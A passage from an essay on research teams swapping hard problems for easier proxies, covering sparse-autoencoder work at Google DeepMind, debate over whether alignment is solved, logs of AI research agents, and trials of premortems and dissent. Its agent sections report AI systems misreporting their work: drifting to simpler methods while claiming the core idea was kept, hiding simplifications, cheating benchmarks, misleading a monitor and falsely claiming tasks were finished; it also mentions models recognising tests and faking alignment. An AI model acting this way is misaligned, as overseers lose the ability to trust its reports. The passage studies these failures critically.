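Another commenter agreed with more of the post but doubted that flinching was the main cause. They thought many more people had never considered what it would take for superintelligent AI to go well. They had met extremely able people who could probably make progress on hard problems but had not asked which solutions would help. They suspected that AI companies hire for engineering skill and so attract people who can make quick progress on problems they are given.

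If that is right, most Carols never reached the blank wall, so they could not have turned away from it. They would also be easier to help. Somebody who has never considered sensor tampering might change direction after a single conversation about it, whereas Wentworth expects someone who flinched to come back with a new excuse. All of these commentators are generalising from researchers they know.

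### Nine wrong guesses at a puzzle

Wentworth mentions an informal demonstration of Carol's first excuse. Raymond Arnold, who runs planning workshops, used the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which players normally learn how a level works by moving around and trying things. He asked people to write out a complete solution before making any moves, give a probability for each step, and aim to get it right on the first attempt.

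Three fairly young alignment researchers tried this in separate sessions. Each studied a level for a while and concluded that it was basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption about the game was true. Each then put the chance that it was true at about 70%, but it was false. The same thing happened with a second assumption and then a third, except that one researcher lowered his estimate to 60% on one of his later attempts.

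If those probabilities had been accurate and the nine guesses independent, the chance of getting all nine wrong would have been

0.3⁸ × 0.4 ≈ 0.000026,

or about 1 in 38,000. The guesses were not independent, since a player who misunderstands a level will probably misunderstand it the same way next time. Counting only each person's first guess, the chance is 0.3³, or 2.7%, which is still low but far less striking.

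Some of the players' reasoning was sound. A designer built the level to be solvable, so if a player has ruled out every other route, the remaining assumption must be true, however odd it looks. The players were wrong to trust their claim that nothing else could work. Researchers have less excuse for this kind of inference, because their problem may have no solution.

Arnold found it striking that some players said aloud that they wouldn't normally think the assumption likely, then gave it 70% anyway. They had noticed their doubt and put it aside, as the people who kept answering 10 cents often did. But the convenient assumption was about the game, and the players never forgot that their goal was to finish the level.

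This anecdote about three people comes from the person who ran the sessions, and it has no comparison group. Puzzle designers also set traps on purpose. A later group, which included more experienced people and several who were more pessimistic about AI, seemed to do better. One member solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given suitably low odds of success. A third gave about a 50% chance of success for each of three attempts, failed every time, and came away unsure whether long-term planning was possible.

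### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

Arnold's players learned that they were wrong as soon as they pressed the keys. A research team has to set up that kind of signal for itself, and one alignment team has publicly described how it did this.

The team works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. MIRI's Nate Soares had already warned the field in 2022, when he reviewed a series of alignment plans and argued that many of them assumed the hard problem away. He supported work on interpretability, but thought its sights were "set at much lower and more achievable targets" than understanding a powerful AI well enough to reshape it. He acknowledged that he was arguing with imaginary versions of the people he named, and might have misunderstood them.

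In 2024 the DeepMind team spent much of its time on *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate neural networks that researchers train on a language model's activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a long dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them. Researchers hope that each pattern will stand for something a person can recognise, such as a question mark or a request for help with a crime.

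Nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses, so the team couldn't check a dictionary against such a list. Instead, it measured how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the activations with a given number of entries, and it found designs that improved this score. But no autoencoder rebuilds activations perfectly, and the team later admitted that it didn't know how small the error had to be, or what a smaller error meant for its goals.

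In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, all on that team, reported a different kind of test. They reasoned that autoencoders should already let people do something new if they were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model. The team chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including intent disguised with a jailbreak. It trained detectors on 4,046 messages and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised in ways absent from the training data.

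The rival method was a linear probe like the classifier team's. The researchers expected the probe to do better on familiar data and the autoencoder to do better on new data, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up chance patterns in the training set. They were wrong about the new data, where the probe had an AUROC of 0.999, almost matching its 1.0 on familiar data. A detector that used a single entry from the autoencoder's dictionary could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new messages.

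They also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations to see what the autoencoder had lost. On familiar test data, these probes scored only 0.0018 lower than probes trained on the originals. On the new data they scored 0.048 lower, a gap about 27 times as large. A team that tested only on familiar messages would have concluded that the autoencoder had lost almost nothing.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. When the researchers looked for dictionary entries that separated harmful from harmless messages, one of the best responded to question marks. All the questions in the data were in the harmless set, so a detector could have scored well by using punctuation. The researchers removed this clue and others like it, which presumably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

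Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues would not have changed direction because of this experiment alone. But other groups had reported similarly disappointing results, and successes were few and often in contrived settings. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), one of the negative papers, found that simple methods could match the autoencoders' apparent advantages. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, co-wrote that paper, so it is not fully independent evidence.

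In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that they were "initially tricked by promising results" for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong rival method. They found this discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!" So people with a stake in a method can find evidence against it if they look for the best competitor, though a group that never looked would not have written such a post.

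By the end of 2025 the DeepMind team had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda described the new approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now names a final goal and then picks a task on today's models that has an objective answer. If success on the task would not make the team believe it was closer to the goal, it picks another task. The team now thinks it made significant tactical errors in 2024 and would have progressed much faster with such tasks than with the reconstruction score.

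This is a reasonably well-documented case of a measure replacing a question, but it isn't a pure one, because the team presumably never believed that low reconstruction error was the same as understanding. It spent months improving the score without testing its assumption that a better score meant a more useful dictionary. The account is also retrospective, and after a disappointment it is easy for people to remember themselves as more naive than they were.

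*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested that assumption more directly, using artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. Real activations may be different, but nobody can count how many of their true features an autoencoder recovers.

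### Disagreement about the test

Detecting harmful messages is a proxy too, and Sam Marks, who worked on the study in which teams searched for a model's secret objective, didn't think it was a good one. Even if an autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into readable concepts, he wrote, a detector using a few of those concepts might still do no better on new data than an ordinary probe. The experiment tested whether simple detectors generalise better, not how well autoencoders find concepts. He also thought that when a simple method beats an interpretability method, people should often lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole, not just of that method.

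Another commenter made a similar point by imagining a model that has no concept of harmful intent but does have one of "schmarmful" intent, which agrees with the human label 98% of the time. An autoencoder that found the second concept would have described the model correctly and still lost the contest, because the contest used human labels. The commenter suggested predicting something about the model instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

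A DeepMind researcher replied to Marks that many results had led to the change of direction, and that if the method were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". Marks agreed that the many people who had expected autoencoders to give a complete and accurate account of a model had a lot to reconsider, but he had only ever expected a rough tool.

Other researchers defended the original ambition. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao disputed claims that it was dead and pointed to progress on finding simpler circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation). Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still includes new work on sparse autoencoders and describes them as valuable.

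Teams that use the new approach could also swap their problem for an easier one without noticing. According to *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a team that scores its work on practical tasks will keep whatever beats simpler methods, even if it hasn't helped anyone understand the model. A commenter on the announcement of the new approach thought that much of the field had given up on fundamental understanding, and added that it doesn't feel like giving up from the inside. The team behind the approach had partly anticipated this criticism. It agreed that, strictly speaking, it had given up on complete reverse-engineering, but did not think that was necessary to make advanced AI safe. It also warned that a lie detector that caught only open admissions would get excellent scores but miss real strategic deception.

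The critics and the team can have this argument because the team wrote down both its old aim and its new one. The classifier team's critics would first have to persuade that team that it once had a different aim.

### Whether the target has become easier

A team that works on an easier problem has made no mistake if the original problem has itself become easier. Some researchers think this has happened to alignment.

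In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (March 2026), Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he left his AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, even without further progress on alignment, from 40–50% to 5–8%. One reason for their optimism was that language models pick up a good understanding of human values from human writing, whereas researchers once worried about how to teach those values to a system that learned only by trial and error. Another was that models have improved gradually, so developers can make mistakes, learn from them and try again.

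Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave the opposing case in November 2025, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned, but he divided the problem in two and argued that researchers had so far met only the easy version of each part.

The first part is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers. People could still tell from a record of a model's actions whether something was wrong, so they had always been able to find the right answer and work from there. The second part is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it also behaves well where nobody can check. There had been real failures here, including models that pretended to be aligned, but those models were easy to catch, partly because they wrote out their reasoning in plain words.

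Hubinger did change his mind where he had evidence. Two years earlier he had put the chance of catastrophe from models that became misaligned merely by learning to predict text at 5–10%, and he now put it at 1–5%. He had put the chance at 20–25% for models trained to pursue long-term aims in the world, such as running a company. That training rewards gathering resources and influence, and a model that acquired its own long-term goals would have a reason to hide them. He remained most worried about this danger because developers had done little such training, so there had been little chance to see its effects.

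One commenter under Hubinger's post disputes that the evidence is missing. The commenter thinks the way developers build today's systems has already taught us something about the hard parts by showing that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimisation. Others in the Transformer article side with Hubinger. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says researchers are still working "on easy mode", and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood expects a lot to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

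These researchers are arguing openly about a bridging assumption, that methods which work while people can check a model will keep working when they can't. The optimists think it probably holds because the change will be gradual. Hubinger objects that every success so far comes from the period when people could check. The classifier team's 200 test statements had a similar problem, since they came from the same source as the training data.

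Good results could mislead even in that period. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to the DeepMind team, the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers altered its activations to suppress that recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The alteration itself might have caused some of the misaligned behaviour. The DeepMind team doubts that it did, but thinks anyone using the method should check.

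## Logs of AI agents that simplified their research task

Researchers who describe their own wrong turns, as the DeepMind team did, have to rely on memory. AI agents now do some of the research, and they leave better records. These agents are language models that write and run programs on their own for hours or days. Their logs contain their commands and much of their running commentary, so a reader can often find the line where the task changed.

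### The planner that lost its planning method

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried four times to get AI agents to produce a complete machine-learning paper with little human help. Agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the ideas, planned the experiments and judged the results, while Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

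Trehan and Chopra found six recurring faults. The agents fell back on software and habits common in their training data, even when instructed otherwise. They lost track of earlier decisions during long sessions, and they declared success when an experiment had plainly failed. They lacked practical knowledge of the field and designed weak experiments. The sixth fault is *implementation drift*, in which an agent that meets a technical obstacle moves from its planned method to a simpler, more familiar one.

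The clearest example is a project about planning when actions can go wrong. Suppose a character has to cross slippery ice beside a pit and may slide sideways on any step. A planner that considers only the average result might walk along the edge. The proposed system would use a tree search, which looks ahead through many possible sequences of moves and slips, so that a rare but disastrous fall would count against a route. It would also learn its own simulator of the ice and use planning errors to correct it, making the simulator most accurate where decisions depended on it.

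The agent wrote a planner that handled one situation at a time, but its training program supplied many at once, which multiplied the work. After an hour, the run had completed less than 1% of its steps. At that rate it would have needed more than 100 hours, but the plan allowed six.

The agent rewrote the training program around a simpler *actor-critic* method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how well things are going. It could instead have fixed the mismatch or reported that the plan would not fit the time. It described the change as "vastly more efficient and aligned with cutting edge ML research in World Models" (a world model is a learned simulator like the one for the ice). The program no longer used tree search, but its file name still included the initials of "differentiable tree search".

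Most of this is defensible, since actor-critic methods are standard and the original program was far too slow. But the agent also wrote that the new version preserved the project's core idea, which it described as training the simulator and the decision-maker together. That was only part of the proposal, so the agent had in effect redefined the project's core as the part it kept.

A Gemini agent assigned to compare the results with the original hypothesis noticed the change. It called the system's name a misnomer and recommended documenting the change openly, though it judged the decision sound. The experiment could not have answered the question anyway, because both the new system and the method it was compared with avoided the pit almost perfectly.

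### The other three projects

The other two failed projects also drifted. In one, on cooperation in the card game Hanabi, the agent twice wrote a simplified program and disclosed this in a note that only someone who opened the code would see.

The other was to train a simulator on a vision model's reading of each image instead of on the raw pixels. A command in the research agent's code cut off the vision model's signal before it reached the part that needed it, so the experiment left out what it was meant to test. The evaluating agent gave the program a low score for fidelity to the hypothesis and noticed that the standard method, which the research agent had rebuilt for comparison, scored 95% below its usual level.

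The successful project also changed its question, but openly. It began with the hypothesis that a jailbreak pulls a model between obeying and refusing, so its answers to repeated attempts would vary in meaning. When a detector based on this variation failed, a revision agent turned the project into a study of why the detector had failed. The finished paper reports that it missed 85 to 98% of harmful prompts, mostly because well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words each time. The abstract states the original hypothesis, so readers can see what happened to it. Trehan and Chopra had chosen this idea because it looked the easiest for agents to carry out, and it was the only one completed.

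Each project kept its original idea in a file that the agents could open at any time. When Claude Code wrote up the results, it tended to skip the early files and rely on recent ones, and the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation. The original hypothesis did help the evaluating agent, which needed it to notice that the tree search was missing.

Trehan and Chopra identified these faults by reading the records. They ran each idea once or twice and did not measure how common each fault was.

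### Six days on an open question

Those agents ran on models from 2025. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, more time and money. The agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. An author of each original paper then reviewed the result. The agents could do the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

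In one task, an agent had to develop a detector that would warn people when a model's predictions on new data had become less accurate, before anyone knew the right answers. The agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues write that it then "reframed the goal": it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about that. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap". Luchins's participants made a similar leap when their rule failed and they declared the jar problem insoluble.

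This agent hid nothing, because the negative claim was the main point of its paper. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had made no progress, which may also have pushed this one toward a negative claim.

The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Across fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but neither started over. This is similar to how some alignment researchers accept a criticism but reply that their work may still be part of a larger solution. The AI reviewer may have been harsh about everything, though, since there was no good paper to test it on and rule this out.

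Kirgis and colleagues ran the detector question again with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same faults. Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they read the logs. The team also disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or committed to a view too early.

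### Agents with a score to raise

Agents can also change a task that has a numerical score. In the weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues, the agents had to train a strong model using only a weak model's supervision. On maths problems, they found that the most common answer to each problem was often right, so they could label solutions without consulting the weak model. On a coding set, they wrote tests and ran the candidate programs to see which passed.

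Both tricks identify which solutions are correct without testing whether a weak supervisor can train a strong model, and the score does not distinguish the two. The bridging assumption, that a high score could come only from making good use of the weak model's supervision, was false. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to remove such shortcuts, but none of them predicted the ones the agents found. The shortcuts also worked on problems from other sources, so tests on those problems did not expose them. The team stopped developing methods on those two datasets and used them only to check whether methods from a third one carried over.

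*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports 39 confirmed cases of cheating (2.4%) among the 1,601 training methods that its AI agents proposed for reducing faults such as deception and flattery. Before each run, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change afterwards. An AI monitor rejected the proposal if the code did anything materially different. A further check after the run, covering the agents' complete records and their reasoning, confirmed the cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it had built training data to imitate the benchmark, and in eight it had tried to mislead the monitor. Some cases fell into more than one group.

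One of these agents acknowledged in its reasoning that its plan was exactly what a benchmark for flattery did, then worked out how to "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". If a person had written that, it would be good evidence that they knew they were overclaiming. Trehan and Chopra quote nothing like this from the planning agent, whose working notes match its claims, as they would for a researcher who had not noticed the swap.

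### How often agents change the task

These studies don't show how often agents simplify their tasks in general. Trehan and Chopra list implementation drift as a main fault in three of their four projects, and one of the two main agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues reframed its goal. The 2.4% comes from short, well-defined tasks, where a monitor compared each plan with its code and would probably have caught drift like the planning agent's.

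Agents seem much more likely to cheat or overstate their work when a task is hard. On coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts, according to developers' figures cited in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that agents oversell their work and stop early mostly on larger and harder tasks. That is one observer's impression, but it fits the planning project, which was close to impossible in the time allowed.

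### Whether the pattern needs a motive

An AI agent has no grant to renew and no reputation among colleagues. If the planning agent could still replace its method and describe the replacement as progress, then pride and career pressure are not necessary for this mistake. So when a human researcher makes the same mistake, that alone is poor evidence of either motive. Those motives may still matter in people, who could make it for several reasons.

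However, agents may have something that works like a motive. Trehan and Chopra suspect, but did not test, that training on people's ratings inclines agents to present results favourably. If they are right, agents and scientists overclaim for related reasons, because people have rewarded both for results that look good.

Agents also learned to write from human text. Published papers present the final method as a sensible choice and rarely describe failed attempts. An agent's remark that its work is in line with cutting-edge research may be what people tend to write at that point in a project. To that extent, the logs reflect human habits and are not independent evidence that any problem-solver would drift to an easier problem.

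An agent's written reasons also may not be the causes of what it did. The planning agent mentioned efficiency, current research and the project's core idea, but perhaps none of these affected its choice. People's explanations of their own choices have the same weakness, but researchers can test an agent's explanation by running the agent again. Trehan and Chopra ran the planning project only once, but researchers could restart the agent 100 times from the point just before it dropped the tree search, with a much longer time limit in half the runs. If it kept the tree search in 40 of the 50 runs with more time and in five of the others, the time limit was a cause, whatever the agent wrote.

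### Supervisors who read only the summary

The planning agent reported that the project had an efficient new training program that kept the core idea. Someone who read only that report would have had no reason to ask about the tree search and would have repeated the swap in anything they wrote about the project. Trehan and Chopra saw something similar happen between agents. Agents that judged an experiment from report files written during the run repeated the good news and overlooked obvious failures. Trehan and Chopra recommend making evaluators work from the raw output.

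In the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, the main agent had specific instructions to double-check the helper agents it started. The team found five cases in which a helper invented or misstated a result, and the main agent had caught all five.

People have less time to check methods than agents do. At half an hour each, reading the 1,601 methods in one study would take about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that when training rewards whatever reviewers approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. AI monitors can do some of the reading, but the monitor in the study of 1,601 methods ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed the same errors they did.

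That monitor also had a narrower task than a supervisor has. It would not have flagged the classifier team's experiment, because the code would have matched the plan. To catch the swap, the supervisor would have to compare the plan with her original question.

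## Trials of premortems, devil's advocates and other checks

A research team could compare its plan with its original question, just as a supervisor can compare an agent's plan with the question she asked. Psychologists and reformers of science have proposed many other checks and tested several. Their trials mostly measured how many reasons people listed, how confident people said they were, or how judges rated the decisions. No trial seems to have measured whether a team noticed that it had swapped its problem.

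### Premortems

In a *premortem*, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein describes the procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes independently writing down possible reasons, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. Each person then reads out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all. The manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

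In one of Klein's cases, a man who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting later pointed out that a new algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops military planners used in the field. The developers already had a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein supports the premortem with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. The study found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein, however, writes that people who picture an outcome as having already happened become 30% better at working out its true causes, and people often quote this figure. Collins points out the difference in *The premortem*. The study was not a trial of premortems either, since it asked people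 to explain events, not to review their own plans.

In an early trial in 2010, Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 students to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. According to Collins, a premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. After the students had proposed solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, had 53 students assess a university's response to a security breach. Only the premortem lowered confidence compared with a filler task; imagining that the plan had succeeded did not.

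Lower confidence is an improvement if people were too confident before. But a premortem that lowered everyone's confidence by 20 points would not help a team tell a sound project from one where researchers had swapped the problem for an easier one. It would have to lower confidence more for bad plans than for good ones, and these trials did not compare the two.

The most informative trial had a better outcome measure. Gallop and colleagues gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to replace a torpedo's contact fuse with one that detonates near the target. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks, by premortem or by ordinary brainstorming. Collins reports that an expert panel, judging blind, credited the premortem teams with more risks that were both creative and plausible. These teams were also better at naming risks that the people running the real project had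 missed. In his dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop claims that the premortem was superior in three of his hypothesis tests.

Teams may not act on the risks they identify in a premortem. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams, 68 people in total, that held premortems early in a year-long project. On average, a team listed 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Many of the reasons were about the game being too complex, but few teams simplified their design. The study had no comparison group, so the teams might have been even less cautious without the premortem.

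People doing a premortem can also list reasons for failure that don't require them to do anything. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports four studies that she ran with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer. The 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did a premortem blamed the imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

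The classifier team could easily hold a premortem like that. If told that its project had failed, the team would probably imagine a probe stuck at 81% and blame noisy labels or a rival laboratory that published first. To expose the swap, the leader would have to describe a failure on the target problem, such as "The probe scored 99%, but a model with a hidden goal got past it." That wording seems likely to work better, but nobody has tested it.

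Asking people for a long list of ways they could fail may backfire. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, had students list either 3 or 12 thoughts about success or failure around the time of a real exam. The effect of listing them depended on how easily the thoughts came to mind as well as on their content. Someone who struggles to think of a twelfth way to fail may conclude that failure is unlikely.

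Organisations that use premortems tend to like them. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. It concluded that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. The reviewers already used the method, and they counted risks, so the review provides little evidence about whether any team was working on the wrong problem.

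### Devil's advocates and sincere dissent

In *devil's advocacy*, a group assigns somebody to argue against its position. In *dialectical inquiry*, which Richard Mason proposed in 1969, the critics must also build a rival plan on opposite assumptions and debate it with supporters of the original. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) describes the purpose of dialectical inquiry as exposing managers' underlying assumptions and giving them a broader view of the planning problem. This purpose is unusually close to what the classifier team needed.

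In a 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's recommendation alone, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. In Fjermestad's review of 52 studies, experiments favoured devil's advocacy and case studies in real organisations favoured dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students, while the case studies used working managers but usually had no comparison group. This makes it hard to separate the method's effect from other ways the consultant or executive running the exercise may have improved the decision.

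Two experiments examined groups' assumptions directly. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus among middle managers. Groups using either of the first two methods made better decisions, and their members reported re-evaluating their own assumptions more. They were also less willing to accept the group's decision, which may be a drawback of these methods. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (1994), devil's advocacy groups scored higher than dialectical inquiry groups on the quality of their assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

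These outcomes come closest to measuring whether people notice a swap, but they don't measure it directly. The managers reconsidered assumptions about a business problem that the experimenters had set, and a group could improve every assumption without asking whether it was solving the right problem. The re-evaluation was also self-reported, and people are poor at reporting how they reached their judgments.

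An assigned critic has a further weakness, because everyone knows that she is playing a role. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing a devil's advocate. The advocate's own opinion was known to match the assigned position, known to contradict it, or unknown. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of advocate. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view.

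Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found the same pattern among 201 employees and managers, whom they put into groups of three. In some groups, all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others they had disagreed. Groups tend to look for information that supports their favourite option, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than a devil's advocate did.

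A devil's advocate may still help when there is some real disagreement. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports a study of repeated investment decisions in which people were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when their group both disagreed at the start and used a devil's advocate. Perhaps the procedure gave the minority a better chance of being heard.

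A team with no dissenter can at least take the case against itself more seriously. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, describes an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about them. The interviewee calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent". This is only one firm's story, but writing such a memo would force the classifier team to argue at length, as it never did, that its 96% has no bearing on hidden goals.

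A sincere dissenter would be easy to find for that project, because Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind already doubt that statements made on instruction are real attempts to deceive. The team would only have to invite someone who shares that doubt, preferably before working on the probe for two months.

### Considering the opposite

A researcher working alone can ask herself what she would think if the evidence pointed the other way. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested this in two experiments in *Considering the opposite*. In the first, on opinions about capital punishment, imagining the opposite result stopped people from judging unwelcome research more harshly. The second looked at how people find out whether a stranger is outgoing. They tend to ask questions that an outgoing person would answer well, and considering the opposite made their questions less one-sided.

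In both experiments, considering the opposite worked better than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This would make sense if people who ask themselves whether they are being fair look for a bad motive and find none. Considering the opposite gives them something specific to imagine instead. Lord and colleagues tested only around 150 people and measured judgments made minutes later.

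The method has also worked on experts. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler et al., 2000), German car experts estimated the value of a used car. *Anchoring* is the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just heard. The experts' estimates depended on whether the researcher had first suggested a high or a low price, but the effect was weaker when he asked them for arguments against that price.

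If the classifier team's probe had scored 50%, the team would presumably have concluded that the statements were a poor test, not that models cannot hide goals or that hidden goals are undetectable. If a low score would have taught the team nothing about hidden goals, it is hard to see why a high one should. Imagining the opposite result takes a minute, but someone has to remember to ask what it would mean for hidden goals. A team that asked what a low score would mean for detecting deceptive statements would get a sensible answer and not notice the swap.

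### Accountability

Research teams already expect to justify their work to somebody. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on the effects of this expectation in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it often fails to improve judgment and sometimes makes it worse. People tend to agree with their audience when they know its views, and to defend what they did when they have already committed themselves.

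Accountability is most likely to make people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares more about the reasoning than the outcome, and has a legitimate reason to ask.

A grant review meets few of these conditions. The classifier team knows what its funder hopes for, and it explains itself after two months of work, by pointing to a result. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people could keep investing in a failing product. Those who expected to be judged on how well they had made the decision were less likely to escalate their investment than those who expected to be judged on the outcome. A funder could therefore ask a team how it decided that its experiment bears on the question, and tell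 the team at the start that it will ask.

Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability reduces only some kinds of error. It makes people think harder and use more of the information in front of them, so it helps when their errors come from lack of effort. It cannot supply a fact or rule they never knew. Extra effort can even do harm when some of the information is irrelevant, because people then give it weight. The classifier team did not lack effort, and working harder would probably have led it to clean more labels.

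### Registered reports

Scientific journals have built a version of early accountability into publishing through *registered reports*. Researchers submit their question and method before they collect data, so reviewers can demand changes while they are still easy to make. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the team follows the plan.

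Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles and checked whether the data supported the first hypothesis in each. The data supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles, a gap that is often cited. The 96% is hard to believe, because studies of typical size would fail to confirm some hypotheses even if all of them were true. But the gap may have other causes too, since researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and many of the 71 repeated earlier studies.

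Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review papers from a set of 29 registered reports and 57 comparable ordinary papers, without telling them the study's purpose. On a scale from −4 to 4, where a positive number favours registered reports, the average difference across 19 quality criteria was 0.46. The difference was about 1 for the rigour of the methods and close to zero for novelty, so the format does not seem to make research dull, which was a common worry. Some of the team worked for the Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports, and reviewers could often tell which papers were which.

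Registered reports are the only widely used procedure in which outsiders check, before the work begins, whether the method can answer the question. If the classifier team had submitted "We want to detect hidden goals" with its plan to collect statements about whales, a reviewer would probably have objected. If the team had waited until the fourth week, it would have submitted its changed question, and reviewers would have had no reason to object.

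### Adversarial collaboration and paid critics

In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design or reanalyse a study together, often with a neutral colleague as referee. One such collaboration found something very like a swapped problem.

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth worked through the conflict with Barbara Mellers as referee, and published the result in 2023 as *Income and Emotional Well-being*. In Killingsworth's data, happiness levelled off only among the least happy people, roughly a fifth of the sample. Kahneman and Deaton had used yes-or-no questions about the previous day, and most people gave the most cheerful answers available, so the answers separated unhappy people from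 everyone else but didn't show differences among happy people. The joint paper concludes that the 2010 study mislabelled what it measured, and would have been right if it had described its findings as being about unhappiness.

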